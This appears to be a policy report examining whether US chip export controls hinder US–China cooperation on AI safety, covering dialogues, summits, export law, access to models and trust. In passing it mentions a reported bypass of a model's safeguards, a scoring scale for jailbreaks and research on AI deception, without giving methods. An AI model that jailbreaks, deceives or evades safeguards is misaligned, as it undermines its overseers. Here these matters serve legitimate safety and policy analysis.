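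Guest and Williams also recommended discussing how the two countries could keep dangerous AI from spreading to others. But they excluded the US controls on China from this topic, writing that they were "unsure whether it would be productive" to put those controls on Track II agendas.

Their own two tests would allow discussion of the controls, since experts can debate published rules without revealing secrets. But private experts can't change the rules, so the debate might not achieve anything, and a long argument about chips could use up time meant for safety. The controls may come up anyway in a discussion of how to stop AI from spreading, because the United States restricts chips partly for that purpose.

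Guest and Williams also mention a political risk for the organisers. American policymakers sometimes complain that their country has to make concessions just to get a dialogue with China. An agenda that pairs chip relief with safety could reinforce that complaint even if nobody proposes trading one for the other.

### What decides whether chips get in

Whether export controls come up in a dialogue depends mostly on its agenda. Each of the Digital Economy dialogue's last three agreements has a chapter on semiconductors, so its delegates have to say something about the controls. IDAIS meetings start with a danger, such as deception by AI systems, and participants discuss how to prevent it. They could still blame the controls for hindering that work, but they would have to raise the subject themselves.

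**The conveners** choose the agenda and usually the guests. NCUSCR deals with the whole US–China relationship, and its Chinese partner is an investment fund whose chairman, Xu Lin, used to work for the state planning body that now approves H200 purchases. Scientists founded IDAIS. Funding also matters. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security had held twelve rounds by 2026 with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li. Li argues that private money helped such exchanges survive when official cooperation broke down. Private funding also means that organisers don't need support from companies that sell or buy chips.

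**The participants** bring their own concerns, but the setting affects which ones they express. Fu Ying signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She criticized American technology policy in her Paris speech, between the Venice and Shanghai meetings, but the published summary of the Shanghai statement contains no such criticism.

US restrictions may also affect who takes part. The signatories in Beijing and Venice included senior people from Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai meeting was the first after Washington put both organisations on the Entity List, and IDAIS lists nobody from either among its signatories. A listing does not forbid such meetings, and the change may have other causes, including new hosts choosing their own guests. If the listings did affect attendance, that would be a more concrete obstacle to safety work than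 most of those Chinese officials describe.

The format of a joint text can affect whether it mentions chip controls. Delegates who write a long list of recommendations can give each side some of what it wants, so chips and safety end up in the same document. A short statement on one danger has less room for such bargaining, and a disputed sentence about sanctions could lose it signatures. If the participants publish nothing, they can argue about chips freely without outsiders knowing. The IDAIS statements do not mention the controls, which is good evidence that Chinese experts will endorse safety proposals without asking in writing for the controls to be eased, but weak evidence that nobody raised the subject in private.

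## Has Beijing made safety talks depend on relief from the controls?

Only the official talks can show whether Beijing has set a condition, because private experts cannot bind their governments. China has not publicly made talks on AI safety conditional on Washington easing the controls. The best evidence that it did so privately comes from the Geneva talks of May 2024, where attendees say Chinese officials pressed hard on export controls. But China agreed to a statement on AI and nuclear weapons that November and to a new AI dialogue in 2026, while Washington kept most of the controls in force.

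### What a real condition looks like

On 17 July 2024, two months after Geneva, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that Beijing was putting off further talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation. He said the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's objections, and that it would have to respect China's core interests and create the conditions for talks to resume.

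This was plainly a condition. Beijing named its grievance and the talks it was stopping, said Washington had to act first, and then stayed away. Lin was vague about how much Washington would have to do, but the link between the two subjects was clear.

Beijing had done something similar in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. The climate talks are the closest parallel to AI safety because Beijing stopped them even though they dealt with a danger to both countries. But both suspensions were about Taiwan, which Beijing treats as more important than any other dispute with the United States, so it may not be willing to suspend talks over chips.

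A government can also withhold cooperation without announcing it, so China's actions matter as well as its spokespeople's statements. Kimmel gives an example from 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met for seven hours in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Washington had already ruled out a bargain over chips. A US official said before the meeting that US technology protection policies were not up for negotiation, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported.

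Each government published its own summary the next day. The comparison below uses the White House statement and Geopolitechs' English translation of the Chinese summary, which a foreign ministry department posted on WeChat.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Its own delegation leaders | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (Foreign Ministry) |
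| Its own agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Main message | Countries will benefit from AI only if it is safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and the UN should lead its governance |
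| Grievance | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Chip controls | Absent | Not named, but almost certainly meant |
| Further contact | Need to keep lines of communication open | Willing to strengthen communication, including with the United States |

The Chinese readout reports that Chinese officials "expressed a stern stance" on the restrictions, but it includes no threat to end the talks and no demand that Washington would have to meet for them to continue. Global Times used the harsher translation "restrictions and suppression", which doesn't set a condition either.

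The complaint may also have covered more than chips. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, mention both the chip controls and Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the phrase clearly referred to export controls. It expected the controls to remain a source of tension and thought it impossible to separate AI talks completely from the rest of the relationship.

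The lists of agencies also suggest that Beijing did not come to trade safety commitments for chips. China's commerce ministry is on neither list, and Beijing would probably have wanted it present for such a trade. The US Commerce Department, which administers the controls, did send officials, so the Chinese delegation could complain to them directly.

### What people remember of Geneva

Four unnamed attendees gave the Los Angeles Times a more specific account of the talks than the readouts did. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The four were probably American, since the article describes how the talks disappointed the US delegation.

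Center, who led the State Department's side, said of the talks that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", in an interview published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found them professional and courteous, but thought they chose not to take the risks of AI seriously. He did not mention chips. The advantage may have included relief from the controls, but his description also fits China's push for the UN to lead on AI governance.

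Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, also took part. He told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most powerful forms of AI and unaware of their dangers. In the remarks it quoted, he did not mention any Chinese demand for chips.

Only one account describes something like a condition. According to an article in The Korea Times, former Biden administration officials said that the Chinese in Geneva "tied progress on AI safety to the U.S. unwinding those controls". The article does not name these officials or say whether they were in Geneva. It also paraphrases them, so "tied" could mean that the Chinese said the controls made progress harder, or that they said there would be no progress until Washington lifted them.

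Later accounts from think tanks support the idea that China wanted relief from the controls, but the writers do not claim to have attended the talks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". He also says that a chips-for-safety deal was "rejected in 2024", which implies that someone proposed one, but he does not say who or on what terms.

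MacCarthy and Schonander likewise describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The readouts only partly support this. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, but four of the six Chinese agencies deal with technology, industry, economic planning or the internet, though those four may have sent generalists. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither readout mentions.

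Chinese officials almost certainly raised the controls at length in Geneva and surely wanted Washington to lift them. The only source for the claim that they set a condition is one paraphrase of unnamed people. Even if that paraphrase is accurate, Beijing made progress in the talks depend on relief but did not make its attendance depend on it, since its officials came to Geneva after Washington had refused to negotiate over chips.

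### A statement on nuclear weapons, with the controls in place

In Peru in November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Xi and Biden made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI".

Beijing agreed to something on AI even though Biden had not lifted the controls and Xi still objected to them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Xi regularly brought up export controls in his talks with Biden. If Chinese officials in Geneva did make all progress on AI safety conditional on relief from the controls, they had dropped or relaxed that position within six months.

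MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each country wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce their position. If so, China made no concession that it could have traded for relief from the controls. The statement shows that Beijing would cooperate on AI without relief when it had to give up little, but it might still demand relief for a promise that required it to give up more.

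### How China won relief at Busan

China has used rare earths, rather than safety talks, to obtain relief from US export controls. In October 2025, a month after Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, China introduced sweeping controls on these metals. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the two governments shelved both measures as part of a truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

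On the day of the meeting, India TV's *'Normal for two leading economies to have friction...'* set out the terms that the two leaders were expected to approve:

- **From China:** a pause of at least a year in its licensing of rare-earth exports, and new purchases of American soybeans.
- **From the United States:** lower tariffs, an end to plans for a further 100% tariff, looser export controls on certain technologies, and the removal of levies on Chinese shipping.

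These terms do not mention AI safety. Before the meeting, Trump said he was also open to discussing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but more than a year later Washington still withholds them. According to CNA, he told Fox News in November 2026 that the United States might sell them to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

The relief at Busan was limited. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule lets subsidiaries of listed companies buy controlled goods again, unless they are listed themselves. It did not take Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence off the list, or change the performance thresholds for chips. The rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless Washington extends the suspension again.

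A few weeks after Busan, Trump opened the way for H200 sales in return for a 25% fee. The announced terms included no Chinese promise on AI safety. Both known cases of relief therefore came through trade policy.

Beijing had an obvious reason to use rare earths rather than safety talks as leverage. A shortage of the metals would soon hurt American manufacturers, whereas the Trump administration, according to Sullivan, showed little interest in AI talks during 2025. Threatening to stay away from talks that Washington did not want would have achieved nothing. Busan is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do once Washington did want them.

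### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Washington's interest returned in spring 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments, and that officials had quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump's trip to Beijing. The two leaders agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

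Beijing agreed to the dialogue before any H200 had reached China. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, complained that nobody had signed anything on AI and no chips had shipped. If China had made chips a condition for talks, Washington had not met it, partly because China had discouraged its own companies from buying them.

The reports from May attribute the timing of the talks to the Trump administration's change of mind about AI risks after Mythos. Washington had also suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 and eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026. Those steps came early enough that they could have been concessions made to secure the talks, and a better mood after Busan may well have helped, but the explanation in the May reports is simpler.

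Little seems to have happened over the summer. In July, Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details of the dialogue, and Kimmel still called them "scant" shortly before the September summit. Neither reports that China was delaying the dialogue to get chips.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during their trade talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said that export controls did not come up in the discussions on AI safety, according to The Korea Times. His first-hand account is the most direct evidence that Beijing has not made the new dialogue depend on relief from the controls.

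Greer also told CNBC that in that week's trade talks the United States had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". The Chinese silence is therefore weaker evidence of a new approach, since He Lifeng may have seen no point in raising a subject that Washington refused to discuss. But Washington had announced a similar refusal before the Geneva talks, and the Chinese delegation raised the controls there anyway. Beijing had evidently changed its approach, at least in the talks on AI.

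Greer had an interest in showing that he had conceded nothing, but his account fits what Beijing published. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and the foreign ministry's list of summit results left out export controls. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closest to complaining when he said that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI.

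A forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, gives some support to Chan's view that China kept quiet because it is more confident that it can make its own chips. The firm expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign companies falls from 34% to 21%. Part of this shift comes from the American controls and Beijing's own limits on foreign chips, so the forecast doesn't prove that Chinese chips are as good.

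The consultant Paul Triolo gave The Korea Times a different explanation, that neither government would admit to progress on chips because critics at home might call it a concession. If he is right, officials may have discussed chips that week and left them out of their readouts. Greer's statement would still hold, because it covered only the AI talks.

The White House announced the dialogue in a fact sheet after the summit. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the fact sheet calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI.

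### Has the new dialogue met?

The dialogue has met once, by Beijing's count. China's commerce ministry counts the September talks as the first session, Global Times reported. Berkowitz's report on the White House fact sheet mentions a "next meeting", which suggests that Washington counts them too. The talks took place before the leaders formally announced the dialogue.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next session to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The session was still due on 17 November when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would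 happen after an alert.

A session on methods for testing models may be a harder test of whether Beijing ties safety talks to relief from the controls. In September the two sides mostly had to agree to talk, but discussing testing methods could reveal something about the models themselves. Beijing would have more to give, and so more reason to ask for something in return.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

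On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. This gave Beijing a reason to suspend the AI dialogue, as it had the arms-control talks in 2024. Instead, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

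CNA reported that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. Xi did say that the two sides should manage their disagreements and prevent escalation, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* took as a veiled reference to the new American restrictions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards.

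China confined its threats to trade. The commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Triolo had said in September that Chinese officials would regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and would retaliate by restricting rare earths. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that an American bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment is "likely to be a pretty big red line for China". He also expected retaliation but did not predict an end to the AI talks.

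Beijing may also have stayed in the talks because of the controls. Several analysts quoted by CNA and The Straits Times believe that Xi sees Trump as a restraint on officials who want tougher measures. If so, Xi has good reason to keep every channel to Trump's team open, including the one on AI. China would then be using dialogue to try to prevent new controls, rather than refusing dialogue until existing ones are lifted.

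The dispute over chips could still hold up safety talks even if Beijing sets no condition. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of such talks had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Chinese officials could see a fight inside the American government and "don't really know who they can talk to". The obstacle she describes depends as much on Washington's internal quarrels as on the controls.

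By then, relief from the controls had still come only through trade negotiations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the results of the May and September summits as new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the truce. Only the truce extension affected export controls, by keeping the Affiliates Rule suspended.

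### Why was there no second Geneva round?

The export controls are only one possible reason for the gap of more than two years between the Geneva and New York talks. The talks resumed while most of Biden's restrictions were still in force, which suggests that China had not made lifting the controls a condition for returning. China also never announced that it was suspending the AI dialogue, although it did announce a suspension of arms control talks in summer 2024.

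The change of government in Washington explains much of the gap, from January 2025 until the alarm over Mythos. Sullivan said that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested. The change doesn't explain why the two sides did not meet again during Biden's last eight months, though Chinese officials may have preferred to wait for the result of the November election rather than negotiate with a government that was about to leave.

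That earlier delay was most likely due to the two sides' different aims. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, which Sullivan thought Chinese officials found "a bit abstract", while the Chinese wanted to discuss the controls and the role of the UN, so neither side had much to gain from repeating the conversation.

This explanation also fits the resumption in 2026, because Chinese views of the risks seem to have moved closer to American ones. Center said in September that more Chinese researchers now take the dangers seriously and that China's leaders speak about safety more openly. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Center still expects China to put its geopolitical ambitions first, so the two sides' aims may have converged less than the new dialogue suggests.

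The controls were part of the mismatch in Geneva, where Chinese officials wanted to discuss them and the Americans had already refused to negotiate over them. This probably made a second round less attractive to Beijing, but the controls seem to have mattered less than Washington's loss of interest after the election. When the Trump administration decided in 2026 that it wanted to talk about AI risks, Beijing agreed within weeks.

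## Do the controls in fact obstruct safety cooperation?

US export controls could hinder joint work on AI safety even if Beijing never makes their removal a condition of cooperation. US law might forbid the work. The restrictions might also keep researchers from meeting, deny them the chips and models they need, or leave both sides too suspicious to share anything useful. The evidence is clearest on the law and weakest on trust, the obstacle Chinese scholars emphasise most.

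### What the law lets researchers share

US export rules cover information as well as goods. An American who emails controlled technical know-how to a colleague in Beijing has exported it and may need a licence. But two exemptions put most academic research outside the rules.

One exclusion covers published information. It is set out in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Information counts as published once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely, for example from a public website, a library or a conference open to the interested public. The exclusion also covers work on its way to publication, so an author who intends to publish may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference.

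The other exemption is for fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. BIS tells exporters that a collaboration limited to fundamental research is not subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements, even when the partner is on the list. An American professor and a scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence could therefore study how AI systems deceive people, and publish the results together, without a licence.

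The exemption covers the results of the research but not everything used to produce them. The export rules still apply to any chips, and to any non-public software the American partner supplies for the experiment. The partners can also lose the exemption if they decide to keep their results confidential, although a sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas or its own trade secrets.

Confidentiality matters more in AI safety than in most fields. Testers often withhold their most sensitive findings, such as prompts that get a model to help grow a pathogen, or a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed. The exemption therefore covers research that is safe to publish, but not the findings that the two countries might most need to exchange privately.

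Even then, a licence isn't always necessary. An unlisted Chinese university can receive much non-public technology without one, depending on the technology and how the university will use it. The Beijing Academy and Zhipu, which are on the Entity List, need a licence for almost all of it. The Entity List is therefore a bigger legal obstacle to joint safety work than the performance thresholds for chips.

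### When organisers go further than the law

In 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association registered in New York, restricted peer review by staff of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for about nine days. The US government had put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List that May. The IEEE's lawyers worried that an editor who sent an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei employee might be exporting technology, so the association asked its volunteers to stop using Huawei reviewers while it sought advice from the government.

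José Moura, then president of the IEEE, wrote in *IEEE President's Column* that reports of a total ban were false and that Huawei's staff could still publish papers, attend conferences and help write technical standards. The government clarified the rules on 31 May, and two days later Moura told members in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019) that the limits had been lifted.

The regulations had exempted manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers since 2016, so the IEEE restricted something that the text appears to allow. The IEEE had reason to be careful, because the penalties were heavy and the Commerce Department had just mentioned it by name in a licensing rule about Huawei.

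IEEE (2019) also told members that its advice did not cover private conversations with people from listed companies outside open sessions, and that they should ask their own lawyers about these. This matters more for AI safety, because a closed workshop on the subject consists largely of such conversations. Talking about published ideas over dinner needs no licence, but a university lawyer who can't know what a colleague will say at the workshop may advise them not to attend.

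NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, made a similar mistake in 2026. Its handbook linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered many more restrictions than the organisers had to follow. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised for the alarm and corrected the policy. The organisers said they had never intended to restrict participation beyond their legal duties. In their statement, they did not name any institution or say whether the error kept anyone from submitting a paper.

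The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars only "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs) and people who represent or are affiliated with them. The US Treasury keeps the SDN list, although the conference's page attributes it to the State Department. SDN sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to those listed, and the organisers count peer review, editing and publishing as services. The Entity List does not impose this ban, so being on it does not by itself exclude an author from NeurIPS.

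Neither case came from the chip controls. In both, organisers were more cautious than the law required, then reversed themselves after members objected. Large associations have thousands of members who notice such restrictions, but the host of a workshop for twenty people may not invite anyone from a listed institution, and nobody would hear of it. The documented cases could therefore understate the problem, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

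### Can the researchers still meet?

In her September article, Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities for direct contact. She writes that they should be able to attend a safety discussion without worrying that it will make later travel harder, and recommends meeting online or in third countries. She gives no figures on visas or cancelled trips. Her complaint is credible, partly because American delegates to the Digital Economy dialogue also signed the request for easier visas. But consular officers decide on visas under immigration law, and would still do so if Washington dropped every chip control.

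Plenty of meetings still take place. Li's essay in China Focus argues that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified since Trump returned to office, while cooperation between the governments broke down. Among his examples:

- Brookings and Tsinghua published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.
- The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for safety research, had 88 signatories from 11 countries.
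- Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how their countries regulate advanced AI.

Li, who has worked at Fudan's AI governance centre, lists exchanges but doesn't count them by year, so "intensified" is his impression. Still, his list makes a general collapse in exchanges seem unlikely. The organising committee of NeurIPS 2026 also includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, and attendees don't need an American visa for two of the conference's three venues, Sydney and Paris.

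The controls may obstruct cooperation more for listed institutions. The Beijing Academy helped launch a Chinese network for research on AI safety in February 2025, a month before Washington listed it. In exchanges after the listing, Li names organisations such as Tsinghua, Fudan and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, but not the academy. The academy is also absent from the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai. These absences are weak evidence that a listing discourages invitations, though the academy's scientists may also attend meetings that publish no names.

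### Which safety research needs scarce chips?

Most of the joint work experts have proposed needs hardly any computing power. Studying large models directly takes more chips, and training them takes far more. Access to closed models, which their developers do not let others download, is a separate problem.

| Safety work | Need for advanced chips | Need for a closed US model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing laws, agreeing on terms, reporting incidents | Almost none | No |
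| Designing tests and scales of severity | Small | No |
| Testing downloadable models or studying how they work inside | Modest, more for the largest models | No |
| Measuring rare abilities, such as advanced hacking | Modest to large | Yes, if only closed models have them |
| Training large models in several ways to see which is safest | Very large | No, if the laboratory has a strong model of its own |

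Severity scales are a good example of safety work that needs little computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A Chinese laboratory could apply this scale to its own models without American chips.

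Some more demanding work is also possible under the controls. Even the rule of November 2026 lets Chinese companies rent the processing power of roughly 750 H100s abroad without a licence, which is more than most academic safety experiments use. But the controls probably do make experiments in training the largest models harder in China, because a laboratory that wants to train several versions of such a model and compare their behaviour needs far more processing power.

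A better version of the argument about compute is that a company short of chips must divide them between building its next model and testing its current one, and competition favours the next model. Safety teams could then get less time on the chips, even though their experiments are small. There are no published figures on how Chinese companies allocate their chips to check this against.

Figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, are evidence against a severe chip shortage. Thorbecke (2026) cites Concordia's annual survey in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reporting that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. All of that growth came before the first H200s arrived under the new US licences. The growth doesn't prove that the controls did no harm, because output might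 have grown faster without them. A count of papers also doesn't measure the size of the models that researchers could study.

Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model they released over the past year. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why the other five had not, since testing a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, and publishing the results takes none. Weak pressure from customers and regulators, or haste, seems more likely.

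### Who may use American frontier models?

Lack of access to the most capable American models is a stronger barrier to safety cooperation than the shortage of chips. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments, and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, that programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, and none of the organisations were Chinese.

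The same month, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff at a meeting in Singapore to give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the Carnegie Endowment had organised the meeting and that the request was not an official Chinese demand. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard of the request, and some concluded that Beijing would try every available route to get the model.

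No US export order covered Mythos at that point, so the refusal was Anthropic's own decision. The company already barred Chinese users from its models, and in September 2025 had extended the ban to businesses abroad that might be under Chinese control, according to Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026).

Access to Mythos could help Chinese hospitals and power companies repair flaws in their software. But the model could also help attackers find flaws, and Anthropic could not have checked how its answers were used in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might be useful for defence, but advise leaving it off the agenda because it has become, in a phrase they take from Paul Triolo, "politically radioactive" in Washington.

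Washington then restricted access itself, though it did not single out China. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying system, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. Because it couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

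According to Anthropic, the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned to a set of approved American organisations, with wider access still under discussion. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander described this limit on access to Mythos 5 as a continuing government restriction.

The June order had little effect on Chinese researchers because Anthropic already excluded them. It also applied to others who work on safety, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. This is the clearest known case of an American export control applying to safety testers.

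The order also raises a legal question for future joint testing. BIS had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown article on Mondaq, calls the department's new position novel and points out that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order. If the department's position survives, a Chinese tester might need a licence just to type questions into an American model.

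Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using other models. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several less capable systems, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. But researchers can't use other models to study the abilities that only Mythos has, which are the ones that worry governments most.

### Is there evidence that the controls destroy trust?

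Chinese distrust of American safety proposals is not limited to scholars who write about it in English. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to Thorbecke. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for human control of AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Cai Cuihong of Fudan's AI governance centre told Chinese readers that China would not accept being brought into risk assessments that the United States alone defines, aisafetychina reports.

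AI developers in China are distrustful too, but not always because of chips. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. This is one person's view, and his objection is to American companies.

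It is harder to show that this distrust prevents cooperation. If new controls destroyed the trust that cooperation depends on, cooperation should falter after Washington tightens them and recover after it eases them. The record doesn't follow that pattern. The Bletchley Declaration and the understanding on military AI both came soon after new controls, and official talks did not quickly resume after the relief at Busan.

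Those agreements required little of China, however, so their timing can't settle whether distrust prevents more demanding ones. Demanding cooperation is mostly missing. The two countries have not announced any joint test of an advanced model, China was not among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and no Chinese institution is in Project Glasswing. Chinese safety research has grown quickly under the controls, but the two countries have not begun exchanges in which each would show the other something sensitive.

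Neither Xiao nor Li names a safety meeting cancelled because of a chip rule, so their accounts do not establish that the controls prevented cooperation. American suspicion is a separate obstacle, as the alarm over the request in Singapore showed. Li adds that because China's network for AI safety research includes agencies with direct government ties, Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's. That doubt would remain even if the US sold China more chips.

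### Chip controls, listings or rivalry?

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would change if Washington removed a single restriction and left everything else alone.

If the United States dropped its performance thresholds for chips, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided Beijing let them, and their safety teams might get more time on better machines. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would still be on the Entity List, Anthropic would still refuse Chinese users, and researchers' visa applications would move no faster. Some Chinese officials and scholars would trust American proposals more, though nobody can say how many or for how long.

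If Washington instead took the academy and Zhipu off the Entity List, the number of chips in China would barely change. But American partners could share much more non-public testing software with them, and university lawyers would have less reason to worry about closed workshops. Delisting the two institutions might help joint safety research more than a large sale of chips would, but it would also give advanced technology to organisations that Washington accuses of helping China's military.

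| Route | Does it obstruct safety cooperation? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Hardly, for work meant for publication; yes, for confidential technical work with listed partners | Entity List |
| People | Probably, but nobody has measured it | Visa policy and political suspicion; perhaps listings, for the academy and Zhipu |
| Compute | Probably for large training experiments, little for the cooperation now proposed | Chip controls, together with Beijing's own limits on imports |
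| Model access | Yes, for testing closed American models | Company policy and wider rivalry; for 18 days, an export order on models |
| Trust | Plausibly, for sensitive exchanges; unproven | Wider rivalry, to which chip controls and listings both contribute |

Chinese officials complain most about the chip controls, but the controls are the main obstacle in only one of the five lines of safety cooperation. Even there, a Chinese laboratory would mostly run the affected experiments by itself.

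## How have Western governments and experts responded?

The Trump administration has kept chip controls out of its AI talks with China, while loosening some controls and tightening others as part of its trade policy. American experts have suggested steadier policies. Some would keep chips and safety as separate issues, while others would widen the American lead before seeking a serious agreement. The consultant Paul Triolo warns that tighter controls make safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider easing them in return for a safety pact. All of these people want Americans and Chinese to talk about AI risks.

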